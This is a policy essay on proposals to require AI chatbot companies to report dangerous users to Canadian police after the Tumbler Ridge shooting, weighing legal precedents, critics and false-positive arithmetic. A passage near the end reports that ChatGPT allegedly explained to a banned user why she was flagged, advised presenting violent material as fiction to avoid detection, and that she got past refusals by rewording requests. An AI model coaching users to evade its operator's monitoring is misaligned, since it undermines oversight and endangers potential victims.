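The 2011 Canadian law is the most useful model for drafting. It requires providers to report the material and preserve related data for a short period, but states that they have no duty to search for it. It also protects those who report in good faith from civil suits and forbids providers to disclose a report if doing so could harm an investigation. Parliament could reuse nearly all of these provisions, but not the trigger for reporting, because a violent conversation is much harder to judge than an abusive image. Diab observes that even health professionals struggle to tell whether someone is dangerous, although they can consider a patient's history and access to weapons.

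Van Dort cites Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, as proof that a broader duty is possible. It comes closest to what Eby is asking for. A service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime against someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities, even if the crime is only likely to happen, and the crime need not be imminent. The same act bars governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users. Europe has therefore combined a fairly low threshold for reporting with a duty that applies only once a service is aware of the information, and supporters in Canada can fairly say that the two are compatible.

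Article 18 applies, however, to hosting services, which store material that users supply. A chatbot does not clearly fit this category, because the company's software writes half of the conversation. The material also differs, since much of what social media companies host is addressed to other people, and a threat posted to an audience may itself be an offence. Someone who describes a violent fantasy to a chatbot is not addressing another person, and the company has to judge whether a crime will follow.

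Therapy is a closer match for the intimacy of these conversations, and the lawsuits rely on this comparison. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. Her parents sued. California's highest court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist who recognizes a serious danger to another person, or should by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim or telling the police.

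The psychologist in the Tarasoff case did tell the police, though supporters of a duty seldom mention it. Campus officers detained Poddar briefly, found him rational and let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff. The case is therefore weak evidence that calling the police prevents a killing, and the economist Griffin Edwards has linked mandatory duty-to-warn laws to more homicides. The case does show that a legal duty can extend to a confidential relationship. But a therapist has professional training, meets the patient in person and can ask follow-up questions, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and does not treat them as patients. Tarasoff was also easy to identify, whereas nobody has shown that Van Rootselaar named a victim to ChatGPT before the ban.

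In the Canadian case *Smith v. Jones*, a defense lawyer hired a psychiatrist to assess a man accused of aggravated sexual assault. The man described a detailed plan to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The psychiatrist wanted to reveal this, and the Supreme Court of Canada allowed it even though the interview fell under solicitor-client privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients. The judges considered whether the danger was clear, serious and imminent. They took "imminent" to mean urgent, so the attack did not have to be expected within days. If OpenAI's test were read the same way, it could have covered a plan that was months from completion.

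But the court was deciding whether the psychiatrist could speak, and it did not create a general duty to speak. AI companies do not need such permission, because no privilege protects a chatbot conversation and privacy law already allows emergency disclosure. The psychiatrist had also interviewed the man about a crime to which he later pleaded guilty. A company that sees only text has much less evidence for judging how clear a danger is.

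Canada has tried to write a reporting duty for online services before. In 2021 the federal government consulted on a plan that included proactive monitoring and mandatory reports to police on tight deadlines. Geist recounts in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that critics warned companies would report too much and become agents of law enforcement. The government retreated, and its next attempt, Bill C-63 of 2024, exempted private messaging and said it did not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, with a narrow exception for material that sexually victimizes children. The bill died before the 2025 election.

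This history counts against a duty that includes searching. It is weaker evidence against a narrow duty to report what a company already knows, because critics in 2021 were attacking a package that contained both ideas. The 2021 plan was also aimed at social media and left out private communications, so a chatbot duty would cover conversations that even the abandoned proposal did not. Supporters could reply that a chatbot company's own product is a party to the conversation, not a channel between two other people.

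### Bills in the United States

American legislators have proposed many chatbot laws, but hardly any would require reports to the police. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Its key includes a code for emergency reporting to law enforcement, but no bill in the published list is marked with it. The list is incomplete, since it omits a Virginia bill that contains such a clause and passed one chamber.

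The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026) would apply to public chatbots with at least 500,000 monthly users. If an operator learned that a user faced an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it would have to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or police within 24 hours. Operators that reported in good faith would not be liable for damages unless they acted with gross negligence or willful misconduct. Violations would carry penalties of up to $50,000 each, and each day would count as a new violation.

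The clause protects users who are in danger and does not mention people a user might attack. Van Rootselaar killed herself, so a lawyer could argue that she was at risk, but an operator would have had to know that at the time. The bill also shows how a reporting duty based on what an operator knows can lead to monitoring. The reporting clause does not require operators to search for anything, but another clause requires them to have systems that identify users who express suicidal thoughts or show signs of an acute mental health crisis. Those systems would give operators the knowledge that triggers the duty to report.

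Virginia's Senate passed the bill on 17 February 2026 with 36 votes in favor and sent it to the House, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026). A substitute text offered in the House in March kept the notification clause. PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* lists the bill under the 2027 session, which suggests it did not become law this year.

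California's AB 1988 would have required monitoring without requiring a report. Companion chatbots would have had to detect statements showing an intent to harm oneself or others, according to an April analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988* (2026). The first such statement would have brought up a warning and a crisis line. A second within 72 hours would have frozen the conversation until an employee had read it in context and decided what to do. The company could have notified the authorities, but its own policy would have determined when. Gluck and Fryc now list the bill as inactive. It would have given users a human check before any police involvement, but a stranger would have read what they wrote.

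The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, wants legislators to restrict disclosure to police instead of requiring it. Its model *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) would bar companies from giving police access to chats without a proper warrant.

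## Why does Michael Geist prefer transparency to police reporting?

Michael Geist does not go as far as EPIC. He accepts that AI companies will watch for dangerous users and sometimes report them to the police. He opposes a law that would make companies report users at a lower threshold, and he thinks the government should start by making them publish the rules they already follow. *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* made this case in the Globe and Mail within days of OpenAI's meeting with ministers in Ottawa. Geist expanded on it on 2 March in an episode of the Law Bytes podcast, *The Privacy and Surveillance Risks of AI Chatbot Reporting to Police* (2026). A companion post argued against regulating chatbots through the Online Harms Act, the lapsed Bill C-63.

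### Regulating answers and watching users

Geist first distinguishes a chatbot's answers from what its users tell it. Before Tumbler Ridge, most debate concerned the answers. The US Congress held hearings in 2025 after the parents of a 16-year-old blamed ChatGPT for his suicide, and other critics worried about bad medical advice. Legislatures can respond to such harms by requiring more accurate answers or barring chatbots from discussing some topics. Geist considers this "far different" from requiring companies to monitor what their users say and report suspicious behaviour.

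A refusal and a police referral differ mainly in who learns about the request. When ChatGPT refuses to help with an attack, software has processed the request, but no employee has to read it and the police don't hear about it. A referral gives the police a user's name and private conversation.

In practice the two kinds of regulation overlap. A chatbot can respond carefully to a suicidal user only if software first detects that the user is suicidal, and under Virginia's bill that detection could trigger a duty to notify someone. Still, Geist's distinction has become more useful since he drew it. If the autumn reports that ChatGPT joined in the shooter's violent fantasies are accurate, the problem lay in the chatbot's answers, which Parliament could address without involving the police.

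Existing AI laws offer little help with the reporting question, as Geist says in the podcast's notes. The best-known, the European Union's AI Act, sorts systems by risk. It places some requirements on general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT but does not treat them as high-risk. A reviewer could not use a chatbot's risk category to decide whether to call the RCMP about one of its users.

### The danger of a low threshold

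Geist also says that if the standards for reporting are too low, users "could face police investigations or worse." He doesn't estimate how many would, which depends on error rates that companies have not published. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that a vast amount of what passes through ChatGPT could suggest some kind of crime or harm, including messages from people with mental health problems, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it.

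Strictly, this is an argument against a low threshold, not against a reporting duty. But a law that copied OpenAI's test might have missed Van Rootselaar's account too. Supporters who want to catch such cases therefore have to lower the threshold, and then Geist's worry applies in full. He doesn't set out this dilemma himself, but it is the strongest argument his premise supports.

In February, Geist told BetaKit that OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable" and wrote in the op-ed that, although a report would have been better in hindsight, people should judge the company by its processes and whether it followed them. That test is sensible, but outsiders cannot apply it until a court sees the internal record of the disputed decision not to report.

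### From chatbots to email

Geist writes that a disclosure standard for chatbots "would presumably apply to virtually all written expression," because technology companies now handle nearly everything people write, including text messages, emails and documents in cloud storage.

The word "presumably" marks the claim as an assumption. It is weak as a prediction about legislation because Parliament can write a law that covers only chatbots. Canada's 2011 law on child sexual abuse material already covers internet services generally, and in fifteen years it has not led to a duty to report violent emails.

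The argument works better as a demand for consistency. If someone types the same violent fantasy into a chatbot, a search engine and an email to a friend, there should be a reason for requiring a company to report only the first. In the companion post, Geist finds it difficult to see a difference, and concludes that if privacy safeguards apply to the monitoring of searches, emails and texts, they should apply to chatbots too.

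There are some differences, though. OpenAI's staff already read flagged conversations, so a duty limited to what they notice would not require anyone to read more. An email also has a human recipient who can call the police. Nobody but the company is in a position to notice a conversation with a chatbot, unless the user shows it to someone. (A human recipient is no guarantee, of course, as the case against Bryant suggests.)

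These differences justify treating chatbots separately for now, but they may not last. OpenAI scans conversations voluntarily and could stop, but stopping would be much harder once police and politicians relied on the resulting reports. Google and Microsoft have also built AI assistants into their email and document software, so a person who asks an assistant to tone down an angry email has put that email into a chatbot conversation. A chatbot reporting law could then cover that email without ever mentioning email. Geist doesn't describe any route as concrete as this one.

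OpenAI's scanning also reveals a tension in Geist's position. He likens monitoring a chatbot to monitoring email, yet he writes, without complaint, that AI companies "clearly recognize the need to monitor user activity". If the comparison is sound, OpenAI's voluntary monitoring should bother him nearly as much as compulsory monitoring. He could reply that customers can leave a company but can't opt out of a law, and that a company searching on the state's orders is a greater threat than one protecting its own service. That is reasonable, but it makes compulsion the problem, and the comparison with email doesn't help show that compulsion is worse.

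### The exemptions in the Online Harms Act

Geist objects that the drafters of the Online Harms Act deliberately left out what politicians wanted to add in February, when the Act looked like a convenient place for new chatbot rules. The bill had died by then, but the government still wanted a law of that kind, according to the Government of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms*.

He relies on three provisions:

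- Section 2 defined a social media service as a website or app whose primary purpose is to let its users communicate with one another by sharing content. Someone using a chatbot has no such audience.
- Section 6 exempted private messaging features, meaning those that carry messages to a limited number of users chosen by the sender.
- Section 7 stated that nothing in the act required a service to search proactively for harmful content, apart from the narrow exception for material that sexually victimizes children.

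Geist notes that the government cited the last two when it defended the bill's constitutionality in the Department of Justice's *Bill C-63* (2024), the statement it had to table on how the bill fitted with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. In *Setting Canada’s AI Policy Priorities* (2026), Geist told a House of Commons committee on 23 March that extending the act to chatbots would mean "gutting the very privacy protections" that the government had added after critics attacked its 2021 plan.

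"Gutting" is too strong, because Parliament could have added chatbots to the list of regulated services and left the exemptions alone. The act would still have excluded messages between people, since a chatbot is not another user, and companies would still have had no duty to search. Bill C-63 combined a duty to report with a rule against compulsory searching, so its drafters evidently thought the two were compatible, though Geist treats them as opposed. The bill's text, the House of Commons' *An Act to enact the Online Harms Act*, would also have amended the 2011 reporting law to make companies preserve data for longer.

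Geist is more convincing when he explains why the exemptions existed. The government's main reason for regulating social media was that a harmful post can spread to a huge audience. A message to a chatbot has no such audience, and the user's interest in privacy is at least as strong as in a text message. He adds that identifying dangerous people from their chats would "almost inevitably" require a company to analyse private exchanges. That is true of any law that relies on companies to find such people, but not of one limited to conversations their staff have already read.

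The Canadian Centre for Child Protection supported Bill C-63 but did not regard its exemption for private messages as a safeguard, and wanted the bill amended to cover them. Its briefing note, *Exclusion of private messaging features from proposed Online Harms Act*, warns that the exemption would leave children exposed to a serious danger. Owen and Hayes wanted to bring chatbots under a revised act, but police reporting was not central to their plan, so much of Geist's criticism does not apply to it.

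He has since moved closer to their view. At a Senate hearing on 21 April (Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, *Evidence*, 2026), Geist repeated that adding chatbots to Bill C-63 as written would be a mistake. But he also said that AI companies should have a "duty to act responsibly", the principle underlying that bill, with "real enforcement" if they broke their own policies. When Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne suggested that he wanted companies to regulate themselves, he answered that he was proposing "the online harms model adjusted for the AI context".

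### What he would make companies publish

Geist argues that Canada's problem in Tumbler Ridge was secrecy. Minister Solomon had to summon OpenAI executives to Ottawa to find out how the company decides whom to report. Geist is only partly right, because OpenAI had published its basic test in August 2025. The secrecy that mattered was about how OpenAI applied that test, including how reviewers interpreted "imminent", how much it mattered that a user had named no target, and who made the final decision.

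In the op-ed, Geist proposes that companies fully disclose their user safety policies, including their standards for when to go further than flagging content or banning a user. They would also publish annual totals of their disclosures to governments and police. If these standards prove "too strict", by which he evidently means too reluctant to report, he says the government should develop "uniform requirements for intermediaries" that better balance safety and privacy.

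He soon turned the first two ideas into a proposal for an AI Transparency Act. In *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge*, his opening statement to the senators, Geist (2026) gave the act three parts. Companies would publish their safety policies, including the standards for escalation. They would disclose which works they had used to train their models, a copyright matter unrelated to police reporting. They would also report each year on "government and law enforcement demands targeting users or content".

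That last phrase is narrower than the op-ed's. Demands come from the police, but OpenAI failed to make a referral in June 2025. OpenAI already publishes the number of demands it receives, but it has given a rough count of referrals for only one quarter. Read literally, the Senate version would require figures that OpenAI already provides and omit the referral counts that Tumbler Ridge made important. Geist may not have intended this, but *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026), his submission to a federal consultation in September, again uses the word "demands" to summarize the plan. Parliament should use the op-ed's term, "disclosures", instead.

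Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's consultation, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), lists five areas where the government might act, including detecting AI-generated content and tracking serious incidents. None of them covers when a company should contact the police. Geist thinks Bill C-36, the government's privacy reform bill, is unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before at least 2030.

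### Could publication fix a bad threshold in time?

Publishing a standard protects people only if someone reads it, sees what is wrong and has enough influence to get it changed before a dangerous user acts. OpenAI's test was public for about six months before the shooting, and no outside pressure appears to have changed it, although O'Leary says the company was revising its criteria on its own. But a few lines in a blog post are a poor trial of Geist's idea. If the law had required a detailed policy, and a regulator and independent experts had studied it, they might have questioned the word "imminent" much sooner.

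Annual totals would work even more slowly. The attack came eight months after the ban, so a yearly report might not have come out in between. A count of referrals would also have missed the case, because it leaves out people whom a company considered referring but did not. To reveal a threshold that is too high, companies would have to publish how many cases reached their investigators, how many they declined to refer, and some anonymized examples of each.

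Even then, readers would have to trust that the staff followed the policy. Geist told the senators that many company policies "on paper look really good, but they are inconsistently enforced". This is a good reason to want more openness, but also to doubt that published policies are enough. Somebody would need the power to inspect decisions and order changes. At the same hearing, Geist complained that the federal privacy commissioner could issue only non-binding findings and then had to start again in court. As a result, he said, the Cambridge Analytica case against Facebook had dragged on for a decade. A transparency law with such weak enforcement would put little pressure on OpenAI.

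The Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2026) records two other witnesses at the March hearing in the Commons who wanted firmer measures. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, called for "co-regulation", in which companies have incentives to do the right thing and are punished if they don't. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, praised the European code of practice because it makes companies publish reports and also lets the regulator stop some things. Neither was talking about police referrals, but the combination of reporting and enforcement powers suits those too. A regulator that could read a sample of the cases companies declined to refer might correct a bad threshold without waiting for a death.

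If companies published a detailed list of warning signs, someone planning an attack could study it and avoid those signs, a risk Geist does not discuss in the op-ed. Companies could reasonably publish the threshold, the steps in a review and the totals, but disclose the exact signals their classifiers detect only to a regulator.

Publication would be more useful in guarding against excessive reporting. If a company began reporting thousands of people on thin evidence, its annual totals would show it, and users could see from the policy what sort of conversation might lead to a police visit. Those benefits would be just as valuable under a reporting duty, so Parliament could require both publication and reporting.

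Geist told BetaKit that Canada might need legislation to establish a national standard if companies' own standards fail to meet Canadians' needs, and he ends the op-ed by calling for "consistent standards for corporate action". He and Eby therefore disagree more about how low a reporting threshold should be, and whether to wait before setting one, than about whether Canada may set one. Geist doesn't say by when, or by what test, Canada should decide that the companies have failed. Eby could fairly answer that OpenAI has already supplied the evidence, because O'Leary concedes in the letter that the company would now refer the June 2025 account to police.

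Geist's fallback would also need limits because he uses "intermediaries" for both chatbot makers and the companies that carry texts and emails. Uniform requirements for all of them could cause the expansion he warns against. To avoid that, Parliament would have to name the services the standard covers and exclude private email.

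## Why do critics call OpenAI's pledges surveillance rather than regulation?

Geist fears a law that would make companies report more users, whereas Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, who teaches health ethics at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia, fears that they will report more users while Parliament passes no law. He made this argument in The Conversation on 18 March 2026, two weeks after Altman's call with Solomon. The original headline, which QOSHE's *OpenAI’s safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren’t AI regulation* (2026) reproduces in full, calls the pledges surveillance.

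OpenAI had promised to look harder for dangerous users and to give their names directly to the RCMP, but it would still decide for itself who counted as dangerous. Bélisle-Pipon calls this "the same unaccountable architecture with a faster trigger."

### What "surveillance substitution" means

Bélisle-Pipon calls the arrangement "surveillance substitution": when a government has no law for a problem, a company fills the gap by watching its own users. He had described Canada's gap a month earlier in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026). The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the Online Harms Act had both died, which left AI companies with a voluntary code and no penalty for ignoring it.

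He uses "regulation of AI" to mean rules about the system itself, including how developers design and test a model, how it responds when a user's talk of violence escalates, and what a company must do before releasing it. The pledges are mostly about what the user typed. In his view, they regulate the people who use AI, with the AI company as the regulator and the police "as the end point."

Geist also separates a chatbot's answers from its users' messages, but he opposes a law that would lower the bar for reporting. Bélisle-Pipon wants Parliament to set binding thresholds for when a company must refer a conversation, with advice from mental health professionals, privacy experts and police. The company would send serious cases to an independent body of trained threat assessors, which could respond without immediately sending armed officers. He would also add legal duties to test and audit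 the models. He therefore supports a form of compulsory reporting, but objects to OpenAI doing this privately, under rules that only the company can change.

He writes that a company under political pressure will naturally offer the least that relieves the pressure and keep as much control as it can. He doesn't accuse OpenAI of bad faith. He warned that if Ottawa accepted the offer, other companies would cite it as a precedent and the chance to legislate would shrink. That prediction has only partly held up. Bill C-34 covers chatbots but lacks the reporting duty that British Columbia wanted, so OpenAI still sets its own rules on reporting.

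### Whether people or software failed

People at OpenAI checked the software's output and decided against calling the police. AI companies often reassure the public that such a check, known as a "human in the loop", takes place before anything serious happens. Bélisle-Pipon concludes that the software worked but the institution failed. He writes that reviewers are "only as accountable as the institutional structure around them". No law required OpenAI to report the case, explain its decision or let an outsider examine it, and hiring more reviewers would not change that.

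The argument fits the shooter's first account better than the second, which O'Leary says OpenAI's detection system missed. Better software might fix that kind of failure. Accountability also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a public board that applied OpenAI's 2025 test might also have decided not to call the police. But the board would have left a record for the families and the coroner to examine, and someone would have had the authority to rewrite the test.

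Bélisle-Pipon calls OpenAI's revised thresholds "invisible to the public and unreachable by Parliament." But O'Leary promised transparency about referrals. The Canadian Press reported that British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents and that the company is fighting the order. An official with legal powers can apparently examine these decisions, though slowly and over the company's objections.

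### Do the pledges leave the model alone?

O'Leary and Solomon described the pledges more modestly than their critic did, and neither presented them as a replacement for legislation. O'Leary called them "only the first step" and said OpenAI was trying to catch signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority of users. Solomon called them "immediate actions to strengthen safety and accountability", according to BetaKit, and said the government was still examining stronger privacy rules, protections against online harms and transparency requirements for AI.

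One of the four commitments in O'Leary's letter concerns the model's behavior, so Bélisle-Pipon is wrong to say that the arrangement requires nothing about design. O'Leary wrote that ChatGPT should try to calm users who are in distress or pursuing something prohibited, and she offered to work with the government and industry on how models should behave when violence is possible. But the only concrete promise in that commitment was to direct people to helplines in their own region. The other three commitments covered which users to report, whom to call and how to catch people who return after a ban.

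It is also unclear how closely anyone in government looked at the model. Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) says Solomon would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine "the company's model". BetaKit describes a narrower review of OpenAI's report on its systems for identifying "high-risk offenders and repeat policy violators." By April, Solomon was talking about the company's protocols. The institute would learn little about how ChatGPT talks to dangerous users by studying how OpenAI finds them.

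Reporting from September makes the design question look much more urgent than it did when Bélisle-Pipon wrote. Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman, who says he reviewed large parts of the shooter's ChatGPT history, told Vennavally-Rao that after the ban Van Rootselaar opened the second account and told ChatGPT about the first. The chatbot reportedly explained why OpenAI had flagged that account and advised presenting violent material as fictional or hypothetical, so that it would "never get flagged again." ChatGPT sometimes refused her requests, but Follman says she got around this by repeating or slightly rewording them.

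If this is accurate, OpenAI's product was coaching a banned user to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. Better referral rules would have done little about that, since reviewers can refer only what they see. Design rules and referral rules are therefore hard to separate in practice, and Parliament could adopt both, as Bélisle-Pipon proposes. The case also supports a reply to Geist's comparison with email, because a chatbot answers its users and an email service doesn't. Amber Mac, a Canadian technology commentator quoted by BetaKit, objected that chatbots are "designed to be agreeable and persuasive".

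### Whether Parliament's version would be surveillance too

It is fair to call the pledges surveillance, but the word would also describe much of Bélisle-Pipon's own plan. A company must notice a dangerous conversation before it can refer it. If Parliament set the threshold for referral, software would presumably still scan messages, employees would still read some of them, and the independent assessors would have access too. Bélisle-Pipon worries that vulnerable people will stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them, but people with that fear may not care much whether OpenAI or Parliament set the threshold.

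The pledges didn't start the monitoring either. *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026) quotes Taylor Owen, one of the McGill researchers who urged ministers to regulate chatbots: "It's already happening, in the absence of regulation, anyway." Owen said the public doesn't know who is doing it or on what terms, which he sees as a reason to regulate. Bélisle-Pipon makes a good case for replacing the pledges with rules for the model and surveillance governed by public law, but not a case against surveillance itself.

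A voluntary referral can also protect someone before any law exists. If the Brazilian authorities are right about the farmer whom OpenAI reported to the FBI, an eight-year-old boy is safer because the company did not wait for a law. British Columbia makes the same assumption about Tumbler Ridge in its lawsuit. Bélisle-Pipon doesn't ask OpenAI to stop making referrals in the meantime, and his essay gives it no reason to. He worries that ministers will treat a useful stopgap as a solution.

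In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, a personal opinion posted on CIPPIC's website in May, Giansante rejects the pledges for nearly the opposite reason. She worries that companies left to themselves will report too little. She wants enforceable reporting duties but doesn't discuss how more reporting would affect users' privacy. She and Bélisle-Pipon both call for legislation, but a law containing only a duty to report might satisfy her, while he would consider it half of what is needed.

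### Keeping the state out, or bringing it in

Other critics disagree about whether the government should be involved in AI. In a May report for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Calgary group that campaigns on Charter rights, Hannaford (2026) opposes both regulating and nationalizing AI because he thinks either would give the government access to private conversations. In Schneier on Security's *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier argue instead that Canada should build its own public AI.

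| Critic | Main objection | Remedy | Who decides when police hear of a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bélisle-Pipon | A company watches its users under rules it wrote itself | Thresholds in law, independent assessors, duties to test and audit models | Parliament sets the threshold and the assessors apply it |
| Geist | A low legal threshold would expose lawful private writing | Published policies and annual totals first, national standards if those fail | Companies, at least for now |
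| Hannaford | The state would gain access to private thought | Strong warrant rules, no nationalization, no Bill C-22 | Mainly judges |
| Schneier on Security | Foreign companies make public decisions in secret and for profit | Publicly built and operated Canadian AI | Democratic institutions, in a way the essay leaves open |

Like Diab, Hannaford expects regulated companies to report too much and become deputies in "an expanding program of state surveillance." He also doubts that regulation would have prevented the shooting. Citing the Globe and Mail, he writes that less than a month before the attack, police returned the guns they had seized from the home. This is a serious point about the police, but it doesn't show that a report would have been useless, because officers who knew about the ChatGPT conversations would have had a new reason to keep the guns.

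Hannaford devotes much of his report to attacking Bill C-22, the federal "lawful access" bill of March 2026, which was before a Commons committee when he wrote. The bill would let police obtain subscriber information on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than reasonable belief. It would also let the government require some providers to keep metadata, such as when and where someone used a service but not the content of messages, for up to a year. Hannaford expects the bill's definition of a service provider to include AI companies. Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) notes that police could also seek court authority to request such data from foreign companies, including OpenAI. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, denied that the bill was about surveillance of Canadians' daily lives.

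Bill C-22, however, concerns information that police ask for, while OpenAI's pledges concern information that it volunteers. Hannaford's main safeguard, a warrant, works well against a police demand but badly against a referral, because police can't seek a warrant for a conversation they don't know about. Hannaford says that regulated companies would send users' messages to police "outside the traditional warrant process", but OpenAI already does this without regulation. If Parliament didn't regulate, the company would go on reporting people under its own policy, which is the arrangement that Bélisle-Pipon condemns. If Hannaford means that even a volunteered report needs a warrant, OpenAI would have to keep quiet about a credible murder plan. He probably doesn't mean that, since he wants to allow access for "serious, imminent, and credible threats", but he never explains how a first warning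 would reach the police.

Regulation can include judicial control. According to Osman, Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner introduced an online harms bill in 2025 that would cover AI platforms but have a judge, rather than a government body, decide on access to personal information. Hannaford concedes that the detailed profiles AI companies can build of their users may justify "carefully tailored" regulation.

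### Would a public chatbot watch its users less?

Sanders and Schneier spend little time on privacy. They mainly worry that Canada's planned $2 billion for AI computing will go to American companies, and that OpenAI lobbied for business in Ottawa while keeping quiet about the shooter's account. They acknowledge that there may be "a discussion to be had about users' privacy", then list how to handle a case like Tumbler Ridge among the questions that democratic oversight should answer. Hannaford reads them as wanting a state chatbot that would reliably inform on its users, though they never propose one.

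Whether public AI would increase surveillance depends far more on who runs the chatbot than on who paid for the model. The essay's example is Apertus, a model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 with federal money. Anyone can use it for free and build on it. Like other models that people can run at home, it could give Canadians more privacy than ChatGPT does, even though a government paid for it.

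If a federal agency hosted a chatbot instead, the agency would hold the conversations, with no company between the user and the state. Hannaford compares this to using an employer's computer or borrowing from a public library, where someone else can see the records. Privacy would depend on the government choosing not to look, which he calls "a fragile safeguard."

The library is an odd example for his argument, since public libraries and hospitals hold revealing records without routinely passing them to the police. Legal and professional rules restrain them, and Parliament could write similar rules for a public chatbot. Canadians might prefer a public one. In a survey for the federal privacy commissioner that Osman cites, 62 per cent believed that the government respects their privacy rights, and 40 per cent said the same of businesses. But the survey measured general trust, and people may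 feel differently about a government that stores their private chats. Parliament would have to pass the rules before the chatbot launched, and a later government could weaken them. Even with such rules, the agency would need a threshold for calling the police, and someone planning violence could keep using ChatGPT.

### What civil liberties groups have said

Canada's main civil liberties organizations seem to have taken no public position on the pledges. In early 2026, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association wrote about other AI and privacy issues, including a public consultation on AI and an Ontario bill that it considered a threat to government accountability.

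Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, came closest to stating this criticism, though she spoke shortly before OpenAI made its pledges. She told BetaKit that the case raised the question of how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state." Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, doubted that legislation would help. She told Osman that governments able to demand personal information will always find a reason why they need it. Both were talking about compulsion, so their objections don't apply to a company that reports its users by choice.

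Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, was more hopeful about rules. At a conference in Victoria in March, he said that Canada could protect both people's privacy and their safety from imminent harm with "appropriate thresholds", but he did not say what those should be.

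## How many harmless users would be reported?

Dufresne's "appropriate thresholds" would largely determine how many people who never meant to hurt anyone are reported to the police. Nobody can give that number for any threshold, because AI companies do not publish error rates for their software or their reviewers. Simple arithmetic still shows why the number could be large and what it depends on.

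### Why most alarms about rare events are false

A test for something very rare usually raises more false alarms than true ones, even when the test is good. When doctors screen for an uncommon disease, for example, the test may be wrong about only a tiny fraction of healthy people, but there are so many healthy people that those who are misdiagnosed can outnumber those who are sick.

For chatbots, what matters is the base rate, the share of all users who are planning serious violence. A false positive is a user whom a company flags or reports as dangerous but who had no intention of harming anyone. A true positive is a flagged user who really is dangerous. The share of flagged users who are dangerous is therefore:

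true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 10 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. A classifier flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Even with that impressive accuracy, it would flag about 10,000 harmless users along with the 9 planning an attack. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 flags would be correct.

Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep all 9 real threats, the company reports 109 people to the police, and about 1 report in 12 is right. Whether that is acceptable depends on more than the numbers. Police might gladly talk to 12 people to find one who is planning a massacre, but they would be asking the other 11 about things they had written in private.

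The next table keeps the same users and reviewers and changes only how readily the software flags someone. These figures are invented too.

| Threshold for flagging | Planners flagged | Harmless users flagged | Flags that are right | Harmless users reported after review | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 of 10 | 1,000 (0.01%) | About 1 in 200 | 10 | 1 in 3 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 10,000 (0.1%) | About 1 in 1,100 | 100 | About 1 in 12 |
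| Low | 10 of 10 | 100,000 (1%) | About 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds four more planners and reports 90 more harmless people. Lowering it again to low finds the last planner and reports 900 more harmless people. Real software would have different rates, but lowering the threshold would still mean reporting more harmless people for each additional planner found, because a strict threshold already catches the most obvious cases. Politicians who want a law that never misses a case like Tumbler Ridge are asking for something like the low threshold.

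The results depend heavily on the number of planners. If 100 of the 10 million users were planning serious violence, the middle threshold would produce 90 correct reports and 100 mistaken ones, so nearly half would be correct. Statistics Canada counts roughly 800 homicides a year in a country of about 41 million people, so 10 in 10 million may be too low for a law that covers all serious violence. But many killings are unplanned, and nobody knows how many killers discuss their plans with a chatbot first.

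The example also overstates the reviewers' accuracy by assuming that they never dismiss a real attacker. OpenAI's staff looked at Van Rootselaar's account and did not report it. If the reviewers in the example dismissed 3 of the 9 planners, only 6 of their 106 reports, or about 1 in 18, would be correct.

### How ChatGPT compares with the example

ChatGPT is far bigger than the hypothetical service. Altman said in October 2025 that it had 800 million weekly users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published that month, estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, those rates come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, though the two groups may overlap.

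OpenAI's post gave no such rate for threats against other people. The crisis figures are a poor substitute, since most people who are suicidal or psychotic never attack anyone. But they show how many users write about death, fear and despair in ways that software with a low threshold for flagging messages could mistake for danger to others.

OpenAI made about 200 referrals between July and September 2026, far fewer than the roughly 8,700 reports that the middle threshold in the example would produce on a service with 800 million users. Even if every referral concerned a harmless person, that would be about one user in four million.

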